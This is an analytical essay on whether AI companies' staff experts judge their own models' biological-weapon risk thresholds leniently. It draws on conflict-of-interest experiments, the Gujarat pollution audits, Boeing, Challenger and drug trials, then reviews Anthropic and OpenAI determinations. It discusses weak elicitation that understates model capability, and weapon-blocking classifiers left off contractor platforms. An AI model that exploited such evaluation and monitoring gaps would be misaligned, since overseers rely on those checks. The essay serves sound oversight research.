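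The sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew their role had affected them but had little idea how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their estimates averaged $4.2 million below the panel's. This is a reason to doubt the Anthropic employee's impression that equity hardly mattered. It also fits the theory of "moral seduction", which Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) proposed in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* to explain why professionals often fail to notice how much a conflict of interest has compromised them.

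How the agents were paid did not significantly affect their private estimates. Some received a flat fee, some earned more when their client got a better price, and some hoped the client would reward them with further business. In the third experiment all the agents received a flat fee, and there was still a gap of about $5 million. The gap was not significantly larger among agents who had spent a few minutes getting to know their client.

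The small payment for accuracy did not remove the bias. The results can't show whether it reduced the bias, because every agent was offered it. Three dollars is also a weak incentive. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that some agents may have kept their private figures in line with the advice they had already given clients, to look consistent, but they reply that working professionals would feel that pressure even more.

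### Disclosing the conflict

Many professions deal with conflicts of interest by requiring disclosure. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argue in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can make advice worse. In their first experiment, students guessed the value of jars of coins, which held $18.16 on average, with help from advisers who had examined the jars closely. Some advisers earned more when the students guessed too high. These advisers suggested $20.16 on average when their conflict was hidden and $24.16 when the students knew about it.

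The first experiment was flawed because people tended to underestimate the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought a student closer to the truth. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes a second experiment that avoided this problem. It had 261 participants, and the task was to estimate the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Disclosing the conflict raised the advisers' average suggestion by about $19,000, from $236,000 to $255,000. Recipients became more sceptical, but they marked the advice down by only about $14,000 more than they did without disclosure. Their average earnings per house fell from $1.37 to $0.87.

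Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, tested two explanations for why advisers might give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect clients to discount their advice, or they may feel that misleading a client is acceptable once the client has been warned. A later review by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), *The Limits of Transparency*, reports stronger support for the second explanation. Participants judged misleading advice less unethical when it followed a disclosure. The evidence for the first was mixed, because a smaller group of advisers toned down their advice after disclosure, apparently because they feared that obvious exaggeration would lose the client's trust.

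Researchers still disagree about how general the problem is. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, note that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm in some laboratory studies. They object that disclosure works best in experiments that make the adviser's lying unrealistically obvious. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had reputations to protect. They found that compulsory disclosure can still make things worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

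The figures most useful for assessing whether staff experts judge sincerely get little attention in the debate over disclosure. Cain also paid the advisers for accurate private estimates. In the house experiment, those estimates averaged about $203,000 to $204,000 among advisers with a conflict and about $201,000 to $203,000 among those without one, a difference well within chance. The conflicted advisers therefore knew roughly what the houses were worth and deliberately exaggerated to their clients, rather than sincerely judging in favour of the side that paid them.

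Money changed what Cain's advisers said but not what they believed. Working for a client changed what Moore's agents believed, regardless of how the client paid them. If the same holds at an AI company, belonging to the team would do more than owning shares to make an expert sincerely lenient, and shares would matter more for what the expert writes in the report. This inference is tentative because both experiments involved only a few dollars, far less than an AI company's shares can be worth.

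### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many of its more polluting factories to commission a yearly audit. Each factory picks and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution in the air and wastewater, and reports to the state regulator. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for two years at about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose these plants at random and left the rest under the old rules.

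| Condition | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
| Payment | The plant pays, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool pays a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Re-checks | The regulator barely reviews the reports | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the readings, unannounced |
| Accuracy pay | None | From the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earn 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000 |

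Under the old rules, an auditor could already lose certification for filing inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But a proper audit of a typical plant cost around 40,000 rupees, far more than plants were paying, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers also sent the colleges to repeat measurements at plants under the old rules, to check how accurate the ordinary audits were. For soot and dust from boilers, the auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant complying.

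The new rules cut these false readings by about 80%, or 23 percentage points, but auditors working under them still reported suspiciously many soot readings just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year and reported compliance about 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore came from firms changing their behaviour, not just from more honest firms joining the scheme.

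About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the comparison plants. This figure is less certain than the one for false readings, because a few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of it. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so honest audits changed behaviour at the plants that risked those penalties.

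Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all four and the sample was too small to test them separately. The changes also depend on one another. If a central pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses, the plant can choose a lenient one. Re-checks do little if a reputation for leniency still wins auditors business. If pay rises without re-checks, an auditor can keep the extra money and invent the readings as before.

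The timing suggests that accuracy pay had an effect. When it began, at the start of the second year, the pollution levels that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at plants under the new rules, relative to the others. But all those auditors became eligible at once, so something else that changed then could have contributed. Tentative evidence suggests that the re-checks also helped. Auditors who had recently been re-checked at a plant under the old rules, where they did not expect it, became more accurate at such plants.

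The Gujarat reform is the strongest evidence that changing who chooses, pays and checks an expert can change the expert's findings. But it dealt with knowingly false reports, whereas Moore's experiments dealt with sincere bias. An auditor who writes down a reading he never took knows that it is false, and a bonus for accuracy or the fear of exposure gives him a reason to stop. Someone who sincerely believes a biased estimate thinks it is already accurate enough to earn the bonus. The reform also cut the tie between auditor and client, while the agents in Moore's experiments kept their clients and only gained a reason to be accurate.

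### How much of this carries over to AI staff

An AI company could copy the re-checks and the pay for accuracy with its own experts. It could not copy the other two changes, because a company chooses and pays its employees. Outside experts whom a developer selects and pays are closer to the auditors under Gujarat's old rules, so how AI evaluators are paid matters in its own right.

Most of the other experiments lasted a few hours or covered a handful of cases. A job lasts for years and brings colleagues, promotions and shares as well as a salary, so it could create a much stronger attachment than a sentence telling an auditor who had hired her. It could also make a person more careful, because a staff virologist will still be there when the next model arrives and may have to explain why she was wrong about the last one. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger, so neither the auditors'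 8-point gap nor any other figure here is a reliable estimate for OpenAI or Anthropic.

The forensic experiment suggests that experts will favour their employer more when grading is subjective, as in expert red-teaming, than when a working exploit settles the question. Researchers could test this by giving the same experts, all from one field, both kinds of question, just as each forensic expert used both instruments. Comparing biologists with security specialists would be a poor test, because the two professions differ in many other ways.

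In cybersecurity, for example, staff experts and outside experts whom the developer does not pay could review the same records of attempted attacks. They would judge first whether each attack ran successfully, and then whether its target counts as "hardened", a term in OpenAI's Critical threshold. Some extra disagreement on the second question would be normal because it is harder, but the prediction is that the staff's answers will lean towards their employer's interests. Suppose both groups agree on nearly every answer to the first question, but the outsiders call 60% of the targets hardened and the staff only 45%. That 15-point gap would fit the prediction if the developer wanted to avoid a finding of Critical. The prediction fails if the staff are as likely to be stricter than the outsiders as more lenient.

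Biology offers fewer questions with objectively checkable answers, since so many of its tests depend on a specialist's opinion of an answer. Even objective measurements can be misreported. The concentration of soot in a chimney is as objective as a working exploit, but auditors in Gujarat misreported it for years because hardly anyone measured it again.

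## What happened when other industries let companies judge their own safety

In aviation, spaceflight and medicine, company staff have judged products worth billions of dollars for decades, and crashes, official inquiries and published trials show how some of those judgments turned out. These experts were not randomly assigned to their employers, so other explanations are harder to rule out than in the experiments. Inquiries also tend to follow disasters. Investigators reconstructed how Boeing certified the 737 MAX because two of the planes crashed, but they rarely do this for airliners that fly safely.

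### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

An American airliner needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before anyone can sell it. The FAA has too few specialists to check every part, so for more than 50 years it has authorised some of the manufacturers' own employees to check on its behalf. Under the current version, which began in 2005, Boeing selects, pays and supervises these employees. When a design team thinks a component meets the rules, one of these employees examines the evidence and decides whether it does. The FAA should then review the work, concentrating on the riskiest parts, before it issues the certificate.

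The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) records that the FAA delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91. An FAA office with 24 engineers oversaw Boeing's roughly 1,500 representatives. The MAX's new software, MCAS, could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people.

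Boeing's representatives had noticed some of the warning signs. In 2016 one of them asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing reviewed the question, found "no real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. Several representatives also knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had found the result catastrophic. They didn't report any of this to the FAA, and no rule required them to.

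This case does not clearly show employees judging in their employer's favor. The representative who asked about repeated activation had seen the problem, and the colleagues who played it down may have been sincere. Those who knew about the simulator test may have thought the delay was harmless or that reporting it was someone else's job. An international review team came closest to providing an outside judgment of the same facts. It concluded that FAA specialists would probably have noticed that MCAS could overpower other flight controls if they had known the details. But the team already knew about the crashes, which would have made the danger easier to recognize.

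In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its representatives about pressure at work. Of the 520 or so who answered, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, most of them more than once, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. People with a grievance may be more likely to answer such a survey. But even if none of the other 1,000 or so representatives had felt any pressure, the share among all representatives would still be about 14%. Boeing's chief executive told Congress that 97% of respondents understood how to report undue pressure, and that competition never took priority over safety. The survey doesn't show how often representatives gave in to pressure.

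The FAA's staff felt pressure too, even though the companies they regulated didn't employ them. In an FAA survey that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification branch said that external pressure, such as from industry, interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff invited to take part responded. The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists over a rudder cable on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787.

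The committee's Democratic staff wrote this account, and both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had followed the rules. US airlines also had an excellent safety record under delegation, with one passenger death between 2010 and 2018 on more than ten million flights a year. Employees can evidently judge their own company's aircraft without making flying dangerous, at least where a regulator can withhold the certificate and investigators study every crash.

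### What changed in Boeing's reporting lines

After the crashes, Boeing tried to separate the representatives from the people whose work they judge. In 2019 it announced that all its engineers would report up to the chief engineer. In 2021 it moved the office that administers the representatives away from the design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it set up an ombudsperson to advise them. An expert panel required by Congress then conducted more than 250 interviews and reviewed 4,000 pages of documents. Its findings appeared in February 2024 as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*.

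The panel found that the changes reduced the opportunities for retaliation but did not remove them. Managers could still punish a representative through salary or the rankings that decide who goes on furlough. Some engineers still answered to their old supervisors and rarely dealt with the new ones, so their reporting line had changed only "on paper". The panel asked Boeing for figures on whether its reforms were working and received none. Repeat measurements in Gujarat let researchers see how much more accurate the audits became, but nobody can say how much Boeing's certification decisions improved. The panel also calculated that product safety contributed only about 4% of executives' annual incentive award for 2022.

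According to a statement from Senator Maria Cantwell's office about a Senate hearing that April, interference with the representatives was still occurring. In September the FAA announced in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) that it agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations.

### Challenger's engineers and their managers

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a single flight. Working engineers put it at around 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300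 years and expected to lose only one.

Actual failure rates supported the engineers. The range safety officer, whose job was to protect people on the ground if a rocket went off course, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. By the time the shuttles retired in 2011, NASA had lost two in 135 flights, about 1 in 68.

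For the shuttle's main engines, Feynman also recorded who employed the people making the estimates:

| Who made the estimate | Chance that the engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

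Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, put the risk about 30 times lower than NASA's engineers did and at least 100 times lower than the consultant did. We would expect this pattern if engineers' judgments favored their employer. Feynman's estimate was closer to those of NASA's engineers and the consultant. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, and he thought undiscovered faults alone made the risk at least 1 in 500. But he gathered the Rocketdyne and consultant figures in informal interviews, and there was only one consultant to compare against.

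Feynman also saw standards loosen as faults became familiar. In aviation, a cracked turbine blade counts as a failure. After many of the shuttle's blades cracked, NASA began to count a blade as failed only if it broke completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. The O-rings, rubber seals in the booster rockets, were not designed to erode, but when hot gas ate a third of the way to the depth at which a ring would fail, officials claimed a "safety factor of three". AI developers' staff could loosen their standards in the same way as they see each model score a little higher than the last.

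The night before the launch, NASA and Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, argued about the seals. Thiokol expected an overnight low of 18°F, and its engineers feared that the O-rings would not seal in such cold. In *Telecon Meeting*, Boisjoly recalls inspecting the hardware from the coldest previous launch, a year earlier, and finding that large amounts of hot gas had blown past the seals. Thiokol's engineers advised NASA in writing not to launch below 53°F. NASA officials questioned the evidence, partly because gas had also leaked on a 75°F launch, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. During a private break, Thiokol's senior managers reversed the company's advice, after someone had told one of them to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The Online Ethics Center describes how the vice-president of engineering, who had opposed the launch,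 changed his vote under pressure from NASA and his own management.

The engineers continued to object. The officials who decided to launch didn't know this, and very probably wouldn't have launched if they had known all the facts, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*. So even experts who resist every pressure on their judgment may not prevent a disaster. At OpenAI, the equivalent would be a manager softening a staff biologist's warning before it reaches the Safety Advisory Group.

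### Drug trials and who pays for them

Drug companies fund much of the research on their own products. *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, a 2003 review, points out that an unfavourable result can cost them a great deal of money. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Their review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, was for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence.

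Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion, according to The Medical Republic's *More reasons to question drug-funded research*. If 50 of every 100 independent studies were favourable on each measure, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would find that the product worked and about 67 would reach a favourable conclusion.

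What Lundh and colleagues call an industry bias may arise simply because companies choose better drugs to test. A company usually pays for a large trial only after a drug has done well in smaller ones, whereas a university might test a drug that is unlikely to work. If 64% of the drugs in sponsored trials really worked and 50% of those in other trials did, honest research would produce almost exactly the ratio of 1.27.

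Standard checks of trial quality did not explain the difference. A well-run trial of a better drug would pass those checks, but so would a trial that the sponsor had biased in a way they don't detect. Medical Xpress (2017) lists several opportunities for such bias, including the choice of question, the trial's design and the selective reporting of results. For example, a company could compare its drug with a weak rival, run the trial well and accurately report that its own drug did better. An AI developer could similarly choose tests on which its model was likely to look harmless.

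Another of the review's results is harder to attribute to better drugs, because a drug's quality can't explain why a paper's conclusions depart from its own results. Conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies, with a ratio of 0.83. If the two agreed in 90 of every 100 independent studies, they would agree in about 75 of every 100 sponsored ones. This result is the closest in the review to employer-aligned judgment, because it concerns how people interpret evidence they already have. However, only six papers measured it, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.70 to 0.98, so the true effect could be very small. The researchers may also have known they were exaggerating.

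The review found no apparent difference between sponsored and other studies in how they reported harms. This weakens the case for extending its results to AI, because staff experts judge whether a model is dangerous, not whether it works well. WONCA's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* notes that companies carry out some studies themselves and only pay for others. The ratios combine both kinds, so they are little help in judging whether employees are more lenient than outside experts whom the company pays.

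### Stock options and silence

Shares could affect what employees report as well as what they believe. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examined stock options, which let employees buy shares later at a fixed price and so gain value when the share price rises. An employee who exposes inflated accounts will probably reduce the share price and the value of their own options. The study covered 784 shareholder lawsuits against 663 US companies between 1996 and 2011, according to Human Resources Online's *Shares in return for silence*.

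The business publication CFO reports that companies granted ordinary employees stock options worth an average of 2.49% of their shares while misreporting, compared with 1.62% at similar companies that had not misreported. Misreporting companies where an employee blew the whistle had granted 1.37%, compared with 2.44% at those where nobody did. Grants fell by 32% after the misreporting stopped, according to Fortune (2017).

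Options may not have caused the silence. A fast-growing company that is short of cash might pay its staff in options and also be tempted to exaggerate its growth. Generous companies might also have more contented employees, who are less likely to report them. Sloan (2016), in a published discussion of the paper, called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects". Owning stock could even encourage people to speak up because, as *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* explains, long-term shareholders benefit when someone stops a fraud early. On the other hand, the study could only include companies that shareholders sued, so it would underestimate the effect if options kept some employees so quiet that no lawsuit followed.

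Even if Call and colleagues are right that stock options discouraged people from reporting what they knew, they did not test whether options made anyone believe that false accounts were accurate. Their result fits Cain's house-price experiment, in which money changed what advisers told their clients but not what they privately believed.

### Where the comparisons with AI developers break down

An AI developer's staff often hold shares, as the employees in the options study did, and may lose money if they raise an alarm. But an accountant who finds false accounts can point to the wrong number and the law it breaks. A biologist who thinks her colleagues demand too much before they call a model's help "meaningful" has no comparable violation to report. The law is therefore less likely to protect her, and she is less likely to be sure she should speak up.

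Drug companies and AI developers both choose which tests to run on their own products and how to describe the results. Researchers could measure a sponsorship effect in medicine because companies and universities have published thousands of trials. If outsiders reached favorable judgments 50% of the time, reliably detecting that staff did so 1.27 times as often would take about 200 judgments from each group. OpenAI and Anthropic release only a handful of major models a year, and outsiders rarely judge the same evidence, so researchers could not detect an effect of that size from published judgments for a very long time.

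Like AI developers' staff experts, Boeing's representatives worked for a company that paid them, supervised them and had a launch deadline. But they had some protection that staff experts lack, because they formally acted for the FAA, which could refuse to certify the aircraft. OpenAI and Anthropic can each reach a finding without an outsider's agreement. If Boeing's representatives felt undue pressure even with a regulator behind them, staff experts could well feel it too.

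The greatest difference is what happens after a mistake. Airliners make millions of flights a year, and investigators can usually tell from the wreckage what went wrong. Suppose an AI developer wrongly reports "not crossed", and releasing the model raises the chance of a catastrophic biological attack from 1% a year to 3%. The chance of no attack in ten years would still be 74%, compared with 90% if the report had been right. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that the report was wrong would still put it at 45% after ten years without an attack.

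Feynman argued that people need not wait for a disaster to learn that a machine is risky, because it will show troubles and near failures first. For AI, foiled plots and small attacks could be the equivalent warnings. They are easier to find in cybersecurity, where attacks are common, than in biology, where few people attempt them. But someone still has to recognise a near failure as a warning, and NASA's officials had treated the eroded O-rings as evidence of a safety margin.

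## Biology determinations: precautionary safeguards and disputed "not crossed" findings

Three of the biology findings that developers published in 2025 seem to be evidence against leniency. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards in May without establishing that the model needed them, and OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Later findings are harder to interpret. In 2026, Anthropic repeatedly concluded that its strongest models did not reach CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, and it rewrote that threshold during the same period.

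### Claude Opus 4

CB-1 had a different name when Anthropic released Opus 4. The wording was nearly the same, but the threshold also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. It triggered a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included tighter security against model theft, and classifiers, which are separate AI models that monitor conversations and block help with weapons.

One of the main tests was an uplift trial in which Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Anthropic contracted the participants through two outside firms, SepalAI and Mercor, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The graders were outside experts, though Anthropic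 presumably paid for their work.

The control group scored 25% on average, a group using the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group using Opus 4 scored 63%, which was 2.53 times the control group's score. According to Anthropic's analysis, a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, and a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, and every participant made critical failures, which are roughly mistakes that would ruin a plan. An expert who wanted to clear the model could have cited either fact, but Anthropic called the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

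The trial could not have settled the question by itself, so somebody had to decide whether its uncertain result was close enough to matter. The control group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high, and no model could have reached the ratio of 5. The averages were also imprecise. Anthropic reported the control group's as 25% plus or minus 13 points. If the true figure was 12%, Opus 4's users did more than five times as well, and if it was 38%, they did only 1.7 times as well.

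| Test | Anthropic's cut-offs | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial, score relative to the control group | Acceptable up to 2.8, significant added risk from 5 | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| First long virology task, best of five attempts | Below 50% points to safety, above 80% to danger | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task, five attempts allowed | The same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions on biological weapons answered better than experts | At least 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
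| Finding | | Could not rule the threshold out, so ASL-3 as a precaution | Below the threshold, so standard safeguards |

Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also spent three days probing the models. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

Anthropic wrote in its decision that it could not "clearly rule out ASL-3 risks" and called the safeguards "precautionary" and "provisional". This finding rested mostly on biology tests, although the threshold also covered chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own at the time and relied on analysis from the British and American governments' AI institutes. The US Department of Energy's nuclear security agency tested for nuclear and radiological risks, but Anthropic did not publish the results.

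The finding on Sonnet 4 is a better test for leniency because it cleared a model. Sonnet 4 scored above 50% on both long virology tasks, which put it in a middle zone where Anthropic's own rules called for more evaluation. The uplift trial had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable. Anthropic planned further tests but said it did not expect them to change its determination. But Deloitte's testers agreed with Anthropic's staff, finding Sonnet 4 similar to the previous model and clearly weaker than Opus 4.

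### Safeguards that were ready before the results

Before it had Opus 4's final results, Anthropic had already decided to use the stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after launching the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company expected its successors to approach the threshold soon. It decided to protect its next and most advanced model whether or not tests showed this was necessary, because it wanted to have the safeguards in place before they were required and to practice running them.

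Because the safeguards for Opus 4 were ready, the staff experts could report "we can't rule it out" without delaying the release, which went ahead. The case is therefore weak evidence of how they would have judged the model if the safeguards had been six months from completion.

Anthropic's expensive safeguards for dangerous models count against the cruder suspicion that it intended to keep finding its models harmless, because a company with that intention would have had little reason to build them. The classifiers needed extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate users. However, Anthropic kept the option of removing the safeguards if further tests showed the model did not need them.

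A finding that Opus 4 had reached the next level, ASL-4, would have been much more awkward. That level concerned help for moderately resourced state weapons programmes and required still stronger safeguards. Anthropic was confident that Opus 4 had not reached it, describing the model as "still far from" the threshold. Opus 4 had done about as well as its predecessor on automated tests, and red-teamers thought it unlikely to give experts substantial help with novel weapons.

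Scores on one of the tests for that level could establish little. SecureBio had written questions about unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms, and its researchers expected human experts to get about 10% right. Claude Sonnet 3.7 already seemed to have scored higher, but nobody had yet tested real experts, and Anthropic did not know what score should count as a pass. It declined to use the test as strong evidence that Opus 4 was safe, partly because gradual improvement can make it hard to tell when a model crosses a threshold.

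Anthropic's policy once committed it to defining the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. According to its change log, the company dropped this commitment on 31 March 2025, less than two months before it released Opus 4 under ASL-3. It argued that dangerous abilities do not come in distinct levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

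Whether Anthropic met the promise depends on what counts as defining a test. Opus 4 went through three biology evaluations labelled ASL-4, including expert red-teaming, so the company had not ignored the next level. But it called its work on that level's threats "still preliminary", and one of the three tests had no pass mark. Critics can fairly reply that withdrawing a promise just before it falls due does not count as keeping it. Company leaders, not staff biologists, make such changes, but the changes give the biologists more freedom in deciding what a result means.

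A precautionary determination also protects people only where the safeguards are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers did not cover the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, often too loosely to stop even the kind of attacker described in CB-1.

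Anthropic later had one of its models screen every message people had sent on these platforms. After the company excluded red-teaming and its own teams' work, 62 high-risk conversations remained. Staff read them all and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company disclosed the gap in August 2026 and raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". The February rating was too mild because nobody had considered this route, so the error isn't evidence that the experts favored their employer.

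### ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

OpenAI's decisions raise a question about timing. In spring 2025 it rated its o3 model below High in biology while warning that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. Three months later it rated ChatGPT Agent High as a precaution, without definitive evidence, and in August it did the same for GPT-5 for almost the same reasons. Yet one analyst who compared the published results found that ChatGPT Agent scored much like o3.

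This could be because OpenAI's experts saw a danger in the agent's tools that the tests didn't measure. ChatGPT Agent could browse websites, run software and work through a long task without supervision, whereas many biology tests consist of separate questions. Suppose two models each answer 60% of a set of laboratory questions correctly, but only one can also find the relevant papers, compare their methods and check its own calculations. That model would help a novice more, even though the scores are the same.

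Alternatively, OpenAI may have finished its safeguards between the two releases. The experts might have held the same belief about both models, perhaps that each had a 30% chance of meeting the threshold, and acted on it only when doing so no longer threatened a launch. If so, the finding on o3 was the lenient one. The threshold may also lie near o3's level, so that a small improvement or a few more months of thought changed the finding.

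If the tools made the difference, OpenAI's experts should still place o3 without tools below High. If the safeguards made the difference, they would place o3 at High when told to assume the safeguards already existed. OpenAI could test these explanations by asking its biologists, ideally alongside outside biologists it does not pay. The GPT-5 finding does not help much, because GPT-5 was a newer model and also had access to tools in ChatGPT.

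### Results without reasons

The main obstacle for outsiders in 2025 was that developers published scores and verdicts without explaining how the scores led to the verdicts. Stein-Perlman (2025) made this complaint about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. OpenAI had reported four biology tests for o3. The model matched or beat human experts on three, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI described the test as reaching saturation. OpenAI did not explain why these results put o3 below High, or what result would have changed its mind.

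He objected to Anthropic's clearing of Sonnet 4 on similar grounds. Anthropic had emphasised that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, but a model can be weaker than a dangerous one and still be dangerous. He also called absurd Anthropic's cut-offs for the uplift trial and for the questions on biological weapons. The cut-off for the questions required the model to match or beat experts with PhDs on more than 80% of them, although the capability threshold concerns help for people with basic training. A novice might become dangerous with help from an adviser much worse than an expert.

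Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities because it did not "consistently or completely" help with the main obstacles to making a weapon. The company mentioned open-ended red-teaming but, as Stein-Perlman notes, shared results only from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, automatically graded question sets made up around 80% of Google DeepMind's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's.

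Relying heavily on such tests removes one opportunity for staff experts to judge in their employer's favor, because a computer marks the answers. But an expert still has to decide what the total score means. If a model gets 70% and nobody has measured how a novice, a graduate student or a professor does on the same test, a staff expert can call that score reassuring or alarming without contradicting any published fact.

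Anthropic's use of one set of laboratory questions illustrates the problem. For Sonnet 3.7, it said the test was saturated and could no longer show that a model was safe. For its next models, it reported the same test without repeating that warning and said they were below the threshold, which required human-level performance on all four parts. Opus 4 reached that level on three parts but fell well short on the fourth, which involved reading figures. Anthropic ran this test without search or bioinformatics tools.

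Weak elicitation is a more serious concern when judging bias because it mostly makes models look safer than they are. Stein-Perlman cites a case from outside biology in which Google DeepMind scored a model at about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then at about 0.72 after allowing it several attempts. He found that signs of poor elicitation were common where outsiders had any evidence to go on, but said his examples were cherry-picked because developers published too little for a systematic check.

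One reader defended the high cut-offs, arguing that tests of the time did not require a model to remember a long project or learn from experience, so a high score exaggerated how useful the model would be to a real attacker. But the reader could not see why, on that view, Anthropic worried about Opus 4 and not Sonnet 4.

### What happened in a laboratory

A trial published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, supports some of that defence. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. The help made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

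These models were of roughly the same generation as Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. If such models barely helped novices in the laboratory, the precautionary determinations of 2025 may have been stricter than necessary. Critics may also have been too quick to infer danger from high scores on written tests. Anthropic's participants wrote a plan in two days and did not have to deal with the contaminated samples and failed procedures that make laboratory work difficult.

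But a non-significant result doesn't rule out a real effect. If the 153 people were split evenly and AI doubled the success rate from 10% to 20%, a trial of that size would miss the difference more than half the time. Hong and colleagues also tested novices, so their result has little bearing on CB-2, which concerns well-resourced teams with scientific training. The models have also improved a great deal since then.

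No comparable measurement shows that a model Anthropic or OpenAI cleared in 2025 was dangerous to give to novices. The best available experiment suggests otherwise, so the case that they were too lenient that year rests mainly on their unexplained reasoning and weak tests.

### A new wording for CB-2

By 2026 the dispute had moved to CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, lists CB-1 as probably crossed, because the model could provide specific information that saved even experts substantial time. Anthropic has since treated several other models as reaching CB-1, including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. It already applied the required safeguards, so these findings had little further effect. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had not crossed CB-2.

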